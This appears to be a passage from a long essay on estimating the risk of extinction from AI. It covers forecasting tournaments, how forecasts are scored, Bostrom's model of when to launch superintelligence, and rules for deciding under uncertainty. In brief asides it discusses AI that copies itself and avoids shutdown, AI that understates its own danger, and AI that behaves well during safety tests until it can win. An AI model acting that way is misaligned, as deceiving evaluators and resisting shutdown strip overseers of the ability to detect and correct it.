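The experts' estimate is eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show whether they were right. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits that explanation.

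People can rationally disagree even after a long discussion. If what they hear is about as likely under one view as under the other (a likelihood ratio near 1), their different priors will still lead them to different forecasts. But the superforecasters and the experts had each also learned that dozens of able people disagreed with them. A superforecaster at 0.38% who gave the experts' 3% a one-in-four chance of being the better figure would have moved to about 1%.

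The tournament's format may have made persuasion harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who could not see how an AI would ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to research on the problem, but the man probably had other doubts that he never got round to describing.

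In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For 2200 the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' answer had been nine times the superforecasters', and was now little more than twice as high. (The survey did not say that AI had to be the cause, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

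### The first 38 results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved, and AI experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

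Experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

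The institute had also hoped to learn whether good short-range forecasters tend to give high or low estimates of long-range risk. They tended towards neither, since the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and the various risk estimates were all close to zero.

If a reader starts by trusting the two extinction medians for 2100 equally, her estimate is their average, about 1.7%. The experts gave the observed AI progress about 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. If she uses that as a likelihood ratio, her trust in the experts rises to 72% and her estimate to 2.3%. The four AI results are not independent, because faster progress in general would raise the scores on all four tests. If she treated them as independent anyway, the combined ratio would be about 65 and her estimate would be just below 3%.

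The AI results are also about speed, which was only part of the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at no more than 1%, even when told to assume general AI by 2070. A reader who fully trusts these experts can get no higher than their own 3%, and she can't use their record to judge Soares's 77%.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the worried group had eleven experts. They read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

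The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their estimates.

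The participants searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The economic effects of AI over the next few years, though often debated, were a poor crux.

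At least half of each group found a question that was 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, this could be a question with a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance of a "no", which would raise it to 29.7%. But the two groups' best questions were mostly different. The worried participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal new technologies would appear or an AI would actually seek power and do harm.

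Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would take after that to far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

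The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore a poor guide to what they think would happen if a company built superintelligence soon. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 2% chance of superintelligence before 2100, and that no weaker AI could cause the catastrophe. His 0.12% then implies a 6% chance of catastrophe if someone does build it. The institute lists the sceptics' expected dates for superintelligence as a subject for further research.

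The specific disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents, and gave more weight to arguments with many steps. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. That is reasonable if the peers have seen new evidence, but a group may be slow to change its view if its members all wait for each other.

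### Who joins each group

Experts on AI risk are a self-selected group. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that many researchers enter AI because they believe it can change the world, and that people who think a technology is that powerful more readily believe it could be disastrous. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment.

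The tournament's figures give some support to this. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The worried participants in the 2023 project were referred by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

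To see how much recruitment could matter, suppose everyone who had been to a meetup would answer 10% and everyone else 1%. A group in which 42% had been to a meetup would average 4.8%, and one in which 9% had would average 1.8%. Both groups would have a median of 1%, but a group's median would jump to 10% once meetup attendees became a majority.

Selection can also push estimates down. Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where predicting no change works well. A tournament made up of them therefore favours people who are slow to expect upheaval, whether or not they could recognise it coming. That habit would produce an estimate like their 2.3% for the Olympiad, and it would mislead them equally about superintelligence if the worried group is right about how suddenly things could change.

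Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. But a reader who wants the most accurate estimate has to allow for bias in both directions.

A person's reasons for joining a field also don't show that she is wrong. An engineer may inspect dams because she thinks they are dangerous, and she may be right. Asking what a forecaster's expertise covers is more useful. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend mostly on assumptions about history and technological change, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed".

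The public's estimates of small probabilities are no more reliable. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

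Forecasters usually measure accuracy with either the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed to make it a penalty, the same forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she actually believes.

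For rare events the penalties look like this:

| Forecast | Brier penalty if nothing happens | Brier penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if nothing happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 0.000000000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot be used to tell whether they exaggerate rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and a cautious one who also knows it but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. On those questions the event almost never happens, and when it doesn't, having said 1% barely worsens the cautious forecaster's score.

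On those questions, the cautious forecaster's extra Brier penalty is, on average, the square of the gap between 1% and the true probability. That comes to a third of 0.01², or 0.000033. Averaged over all questions, it is 0.00000033. Under the logarithmic score, the extra penalty averages about a quarter of 0.01, or 0.0025, on the rare questions and 0.000025 over all questions.

Luck swamps differences that small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so luck typically moves it by about 0.3. In an average over many questions, the effect of luck shrinks with the square root of their number. To bring it down to the size of the perfect forecaster's advantage takes:

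0.1 / 0.000025² = about 160 million questions under the logarithmic score

0.1 / 0.00000033² = about 900 billion questions under the Brier score

They therefore conclude that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million questions with one score and a trillion with the other.

These numbers apply when the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, so it cancels out. About 100,000 shared questions would then give the perfect forecaster a 95% chance of coming out ahead under either score. If the organisers asked only about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 questions would be enough.

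Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. Someone who gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance expects about three to happen. If none does, she has probably been exaggerating, since that would happen only 5% of the time if her forecasts were right. Testing smaller probabilities takes more events. The organisers would need about 30,000 to catch someone who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million.

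So a determined institute could find out who exaggerates rare risks in general, but it would have to test forecasters on events such as floods, coups and plane crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection then applies. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would not convince anyone. A good record on floods is a little more relevant to superintelligence than a record on elections is to aliens, but nobody can say how much more.

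They also think the logarithmic score tempts people to report higher probabilities, because the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite. A forecaster torn equally between one in a million and 1% does best by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is far above her lower figure, but it is also the right number for calculating expected deaths.

### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

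Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring for them. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The idea is that if everyone is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work it out too. In an earlier trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

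Hadshar reports that the fifth of participants who scored best on this measure were less worried about AI. The 16 superforecasters among them gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The five AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. Someone who trusted this measure would lower their estimate of the risk considerably.

But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. The two groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have known each other's opinions without knowing more about AI. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, which lowers a reciprocal score even if the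 worry is justified.

In later tournaments, a participant who wants to predict the next group's answer can look up the 2022 medians and adjust them slightly. If enough people do that, forecasts will cluster around the old numbers, and the agreement will look like evidence that those numbers are right.

Some questions put to the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have no clear-cut result, so panellists predict how the panel itself will later vote. This method led the panel's first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to confuse vote shares with probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* separates the questions the report had mixed up.

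The difference can be large. Suppose a panellist sees a 30% chance of rapid AI progress, in which case 90% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance of slower progress, in which case only 5% will. Asked what share will choose "rapid", she could reasonably answer 5%, the most likely share, or 30.5%, the average. If she answers 5% and the institute reports it as a probability, readers will think she considers rapid progress very unlikely, when she gives it a 30% chance.

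### Forecasts overtaken by events

The panel repeats some questions, which shows how forecasters respond to news. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months, although three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point.

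In the same 2026 survey, panellists predicted what METR's time horizon for software tasks at 80% reliability would be by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours.

Forecasters did worse on mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts when AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. That November, the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the next problem would be solved in September 2031, and the Riemann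 hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in December 2059.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society called it a milestone in the history of mathematics and noted that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had confirmed every step.

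Events given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single occurrence doesn't refute the forecast. But the result does favour some of the panel's experts over others. A quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less. Because 50% is five times 10%, the result raises the credibility of someone who said 50% fivefold relative to someone who said 10%.

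The panellists' reasons matter more than the factor. Some gave low figures because the rules require at least two years between publication and prize. That objection still holds for 2027, because two years from November 2026 is November 2028. Others thought current kinds of AI could not do creative mathematics at that level, and they were wrong. Anyone who doubts for the same reason that superintelligence is possible should reconsider. The proof is much less informative for someone who expects superintelligence but thinks people will be able to control it, because it is evidence of AI's abilities, not of what AI will try to do.

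### Would better forecasters help?

AI systems have become good forecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced *ForecastBench*, a test of 1,000 automatically generated questions about future events. They update the questions regularly so that no system can have seen the answers. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on this test. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that the difference was no longer statistically detectable. A year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he changed his mind.

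Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had questioned the test earlier in the year. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the human results came from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems answer newer questions, many of them about weather, sport and financial data. The test's organisers adjust for difficulty, but the comparison is still indirect. These are real weaknesses, even though Good Judgment has an obvious interest in pointing them out.

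A direct contest on Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every individual bot.

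Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the open question is how far this success extends to unusual kinds of forecast. One kind is conditional, such as how an election victory for one party would change the chance of a stock-market crash. If the party loses, nobody can score the forecast. Most forecasts about superintelligence are conditional, because they concern what would happen if someone built it under given rules.

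The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which a group of leading language models estimates the risk of various catastrophes. Such models could remove one obstacle, since they can answer 100,000 questions about rare events and no person can. The dashboard will also quickly show how news changes their estimates. But the models have learned from the same published arguments and median forecasts as everyone else, so their agreement with a human panel is only weak evidence that the panel is right. An AI system that intended to turn against people would also have a reason to give a low estimate of that risk.

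Better forecasters, human or artificial, would help most with questions that resolve in time. The invented forecast that put the danger of superintelligence at 15% included a 35% chance that, by the end of 2028, developers will have failed to predict how each new model misbehaves. A forecaster with a good record on AI research could improve that estimate, and everyone could check it in 2029. The forecast also assumed that such a failure is 60% likely if doom is coming and 30% likely if it is not. Those two figures determine how much a failure should raise the estimated danger, and no forecaster has a record on questions like them.

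## Working out how much evidence the stakes require

Perhaps no one will ever have a track record on questions like those, but a government may not need one, because how accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. A very rough estimate of the risk is enough to settle some decisions, while even a careful panel's forecast is too vague to settle others.

### When a precaution pays

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cost *L*. A precaution that costs *C* would remove a share *s* of the risk. On average it saves *p* × *L* × *s*, so it is worth taking when:

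*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* × *s*)

Say everything people would lose through extinction is worth 100 units, and delaying superintelligence would lose them 1 unit but halve the risk. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of extinction without it is above 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%.

A minister who can say only that the risk is somewhere between 10% and 70% has enough evidence and should choose the delay, because it costs 1 unit and would save 5 at the bottom of her range and 35 at the top. Her colleague puts the risk between 0.5% and 12%. Although his range is much narrower, he needs better evidence to decide, because the delay would save 6 units at the top of his range but only a quarter of a unit at the bottom, which is less than it costs.

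In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100 was above this threshold and would justify the delay, but the superforecasters' 0.38% was below it. If the delay meant losing a tenth of a unit, the threshold would be 0.2% and both groups should accept it. At Geoffrey Irving's 50%, a delay that halved the risk would be worth up to 25 units.

The share of the risk that a delay removes matters as much as the risk itself. If the delay removed only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. If the delay drove the work to less careful developers and made extinction more likely, no probability would be high enough to justify it.

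### What there is to gain by finding out first

Officials often prefer to commission a study before they pay for a precaution, but the study is useful only if its result could change what they do.

An official who puts the risk at 3% would choose the delay now, for an average gain of 0.5 units. She could instead wait for an experiment whose bad result has a 60% chance of appearing if doom is coming and a 30% chance if it is not. A bad result would raise her estimate to 5.8%, and she would still choose the delay. A good result would lower it to 1.7%, and she would skip the delay. Waiting for the experiment raises her average gain to 0.59 units, so the experiment is worth 0.09 units to her, provided that she can still impose the delay afterwards.

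The same experiment is worth nothing to an official whose estimate starts at 15%, because a good result would lower it only to 9% and he would still choose the delay. It is also worth nothing to an official who starts at 0.5%, because a bad result would raise his estimate only to 1%. This second official would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4 to change his mind.

If rival theories of AI predict the same uneventful years, nothing the officials expect to see in that time has a likelihood ratio far from 1, so they can't learn which theory is right just by waiting, however long they wait. They would do better to fund research on questions to which the theories imply different answers, such as whether developers can predict a new model's misbehaviour before they test it.

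Time can still be useful in another way, because engineers may use it to make the system safer. That lowers the risk itself, not just people's uncertainty about it. How long this is worth waiting for depends on what would be lost by delaying.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how much harm delaying superintelligence would do. His earlier work, which did much to make human extinction a subject of study, stressed the enormous number of people who might live in future, but here he counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian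 roulette.

He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it now then raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

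Waiting might be better than either option, because safety work could lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. These are some of the waits that maximise life expectancy:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
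| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The model gives a short wait when safety work quickly removes most of the risk. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk at all, people die during the wait for no benefit, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk. The model gives long waits when the risk is high and falls slowly.

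In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also adds safety tests, which restore the value of information. The decision-maker starts by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Engineers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk, so a system with a 95% risk nearly always fails. The best policy is now to launch early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date.

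That is a sensible policy if such tests exist. But the model assumes that a system fails tests about as often as it would kill everyone, and an AI that behaves well until it can win would pass every test.

### Why the wait could be eight months or 29 years

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They could hold that position and still accept his arithmetic, because in his own table the best choice at a 99% risk with no safety progress is never to launch. Much of their disagreement with him is about how great the danger is and how fast research can reduce it.

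Other critics would reject his conclusion even at a moderate risk. Take a danger of 20% that falls by 10% a year, for which Bostrom's basic model recommends waiting eight months. His formula implies that waiting stops paying once the risk is down to:

(death rate before launch − death rate after success) / (death rate before launch + rate at which the risk falls)

With his figures this is (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105), or 18.6%. (An annual fall of 10% is a continuous rate of about 0.105.)

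The 2.5% death rate is too high for this purpose. It treats 40 remaining years as a constant yearly risk, but most people die old. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. With that rate in the formula, the risk has to fall to about 6% before launch, and the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. (It would be slightly shorter in practice, since people now alive will be older by then and die at a higher rate.)

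Whose lives count makes an even larger difference. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want besides their own well-being. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life. He would also want a solid majority of the world's people to consent before anyone took such a gamble.

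One comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the 20% case, they would then wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would reduce their remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

Someone who cared only about whether humanity survived would wait longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching against the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. In this model, the best time to launch is when waiting another year would add as much risk from those dangers as it would remove from AI. If wars, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction a year (an invented figure), the 20% risk from AI has to fall to about 0.9%, which takes 29 years. Binder was surprised by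 how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept a higher one.

| What changes, starting from a 20% risk that falls 10% a year | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Bostrom's basic model) | 19% | 8 months |
| People value each future year 3% less than the year before | 15% | 2.6 years |
| The death rate is the actual 0.8% | 6% | 11 years |
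| People give up 10% of life expectancy for posterity | 6% | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 0.9% | 29 years |

The 3% discount has a larger effect on the original choice between now and never, where it lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. With the discount, a life expectancy of 1,400 years at a constant death rate is worth only about 33 of today's years, compared with 18 for the 40 years people already have.

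Bostrom accepts much of this. He told critics that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view all things considered, and that he wanted to see what it implied. Another commenter defended him by pointing to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But people can care less about posterity than about their own children and still give it some weight, while the model gives it none.

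Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The first calculation would then favour killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years, because that averages 42 years per person across the whole population. Bostrom answered that the calculation was meant to show only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable.

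He also says that his models do not support any particular policy, partly because a real pause might be badly run. It could come too early and discredit a later one, push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Estimates of how much risk a pause would remove and how much would be lost by pausing should include these possibilities, which can change the answer as much as the probability of doom can.

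### Do enormous stakes settle everything?

If future people count, the loss from extinction may be far more than 100 units, and the threshold for acting falls as the loss grows. Blaise Pascal reasoned similarly in the seventeenth century when he argued that it is rational to believe in God if there is any chance that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics say that people who warn about AI risk make the same argument about extinction.

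Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The claim assumes that at least ten million billion lives are at stake. On that assumption, a precaution that killed a million people but removed the whole risk would be worth taking if the chance of existential catastrophe was one in ten billion. Häggström had written in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking the claim literally.

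At such tiny probabilities the argument can support either side. A pause with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a permanent ban that deprives humanity of most of its future. Nobody can tell which chance is bigger. When the probabilities are larger, people can at least argue about them. If a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 12% to 6%, and a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction, the pause would need a 6% chance of becoming permanent to cancel the benefit. Historians of treaties might be able to help judge whether the chance is that high.

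Most of the probabilities in this dispute are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, comes to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Someone who thinks the probability is one in a billion can fairly object that this is a Pascal's wager, but then the disagreement is about the probability.

The problem can still return when estimating how much of the risk an action removes. Suppose the danger is 10% and a letter to a legislator has a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing about a law that eliminates it. On average the letter saves 0.8 lives, which would easily justify sending it if the estimate were reliable. But nobody could tell one in a billion from one in a trillion here, so the 0.8 is worthless as a guide. A government that can pass the law itself doesn't have this difficulty.

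### "Nobody knows" is not reassuring

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander says the economist Tyler Cowen argues in an essay that because nobody has any idea how AI will go, it will be fine. Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy.

Cowen pointed out that nobody foresaw the effects of printing or fossil fuels when people began using them. He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied with the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, and few people would find that uncertainty comforting.

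Alexander considers three arguments that might connect Cowen's two steps, and he objects to each. The first is that none of the roughly a hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. Alexander can answer that about a dozen times a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out. These reference classes suggest risks of about 0% and 100%, and somebody has to argue for one over the other. The second argument is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance, but a person could halve that by thinking up another hundred. The third is that people should treat a risk as zero until someone proves it. Alexander says that doctors did this early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they took the lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

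Cowen does have a better point. It is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated world would hold together, so people who argue about AI for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. That is a reason to lower an estimate, but by a limited amount. If a person at 12% decides that vivid stories have tripled her figure, she should go down to 4%, which is still above the 2% threshold. To reject that delay on these grounds, Cowen would have to say that the risk is below 2%, and "distant possibility" doesn't say whether it is. (He could argue instead that people who want restrictions must prove their case, but that is a rule about who has to justify what, not an estimate of the danger.)

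A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* pointed out that deep uncertainty should move both optimists and pessimists toward the middle. It is a mistake to conclude that superintelligence will kill us because nobody can show that it is safe. Cowen makes the same mistake in reaching the opposite conclusion.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

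A committee whose members can't agree on any probability may still have to choose. Economists and philosophers have proposed rules for such choices that use only how good or bad each result would be. The table below uses invented values, where 0 is extinction, 100 is a superintelligence that goes well immediately, and 40 is a world that never builds one. Each column is a different model of the danger.

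| Option | Safe already | Safe after ten years of research | Never safe with known methods | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 90 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| Build only after passing tests | 80 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

A committee that wants to avoid the worst case compares the lowest score in each row and chooses never to build. It would make the same choice even if everyone thought there was only a one-in-a-billion chance that known methods could never be safe. The rule also fails if a member points out that a war or an engineered virus might destroy a world that has no superintelligence to prevent it. That adds a column in which never building scores 0. Every option could then end in extinction, except possibly the one with tests. If that one could too, all the options have the same lowest score, and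 the committee can't use the rule to choose between them.

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same column. Building now has a largest regret of 90, because waiting would have scored 90 in the second column. A committee that minimizes its largest regret chooses to build only after tests, because that option's largest regret is only 20. But adding an option that the committee would reject can change its choice. Suppose someone proposes a different kind of AI that would score 100 in the third column and 0 in the others. The committee rejects it, but the best score in the third column is now 100, so the largest regret for building after tests rises to 70, while the figure for never building stays at 60. The committee therefore switches to never building.

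The committee could instead look for a policy that does tolerably under every model. If the minimum tolerable value is 30, building after tests and never building both qualify. If the minimum is 35, only never building qualifies, and if it is 50, no policy does. The committee has to choose a minimum, and its members will probably disagree about it for the same reasons that they disagreed about the probabilities.

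All these rules also depend on which models the committee includes as columns. If it left out the third model as too far-fetched, the worst-case rule would recommend waiting ten years and then building. A member who says a model is too unlikely to include is assigning it a probability without stating one.

The committee may not need an exact probability either. If its members agree that the chance of the third column is between 40% and 80%, building only after tests has the highest average score, however they divide the remaining probability between the other two. But the 30 in that row depends on tests usually catching a system that known methods can't make safe. If such a system would pass as easily as a safe one, the 30 becomes 0, and the committee would do at least as well under every model by waiting ten years and skipping the tests.

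## Deciding who must prove what, and what would count as proof

A committee that plans to build superintelligence only after tests has to know whether those tests would catch a dangerous system. If its engineers can't show that the tests would, and critics can't show that they wouldn't, the burden of proof determines which side loses. A separate rule, the standard of evidence, sets how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone may act on it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and the standard is high, so a jury in doubt acquits.

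The burden of proof can by itself decide whether work on superintelligence goes ahead. The delay was worthwhile if the risk of extinction was above 2%. Suppose a side proves its case only by convincing reasonable people who started out against it. Supporters of the delay can't prove that the risk is above 2%, because the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Developers can't prove that it is below 2% either, because Geoffrey Irving puts it at 50%. So on the same evidence, the work goes ahead if the supporters of the delay have the burden of proof and stops if the developers have it.

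### Restricters or developers

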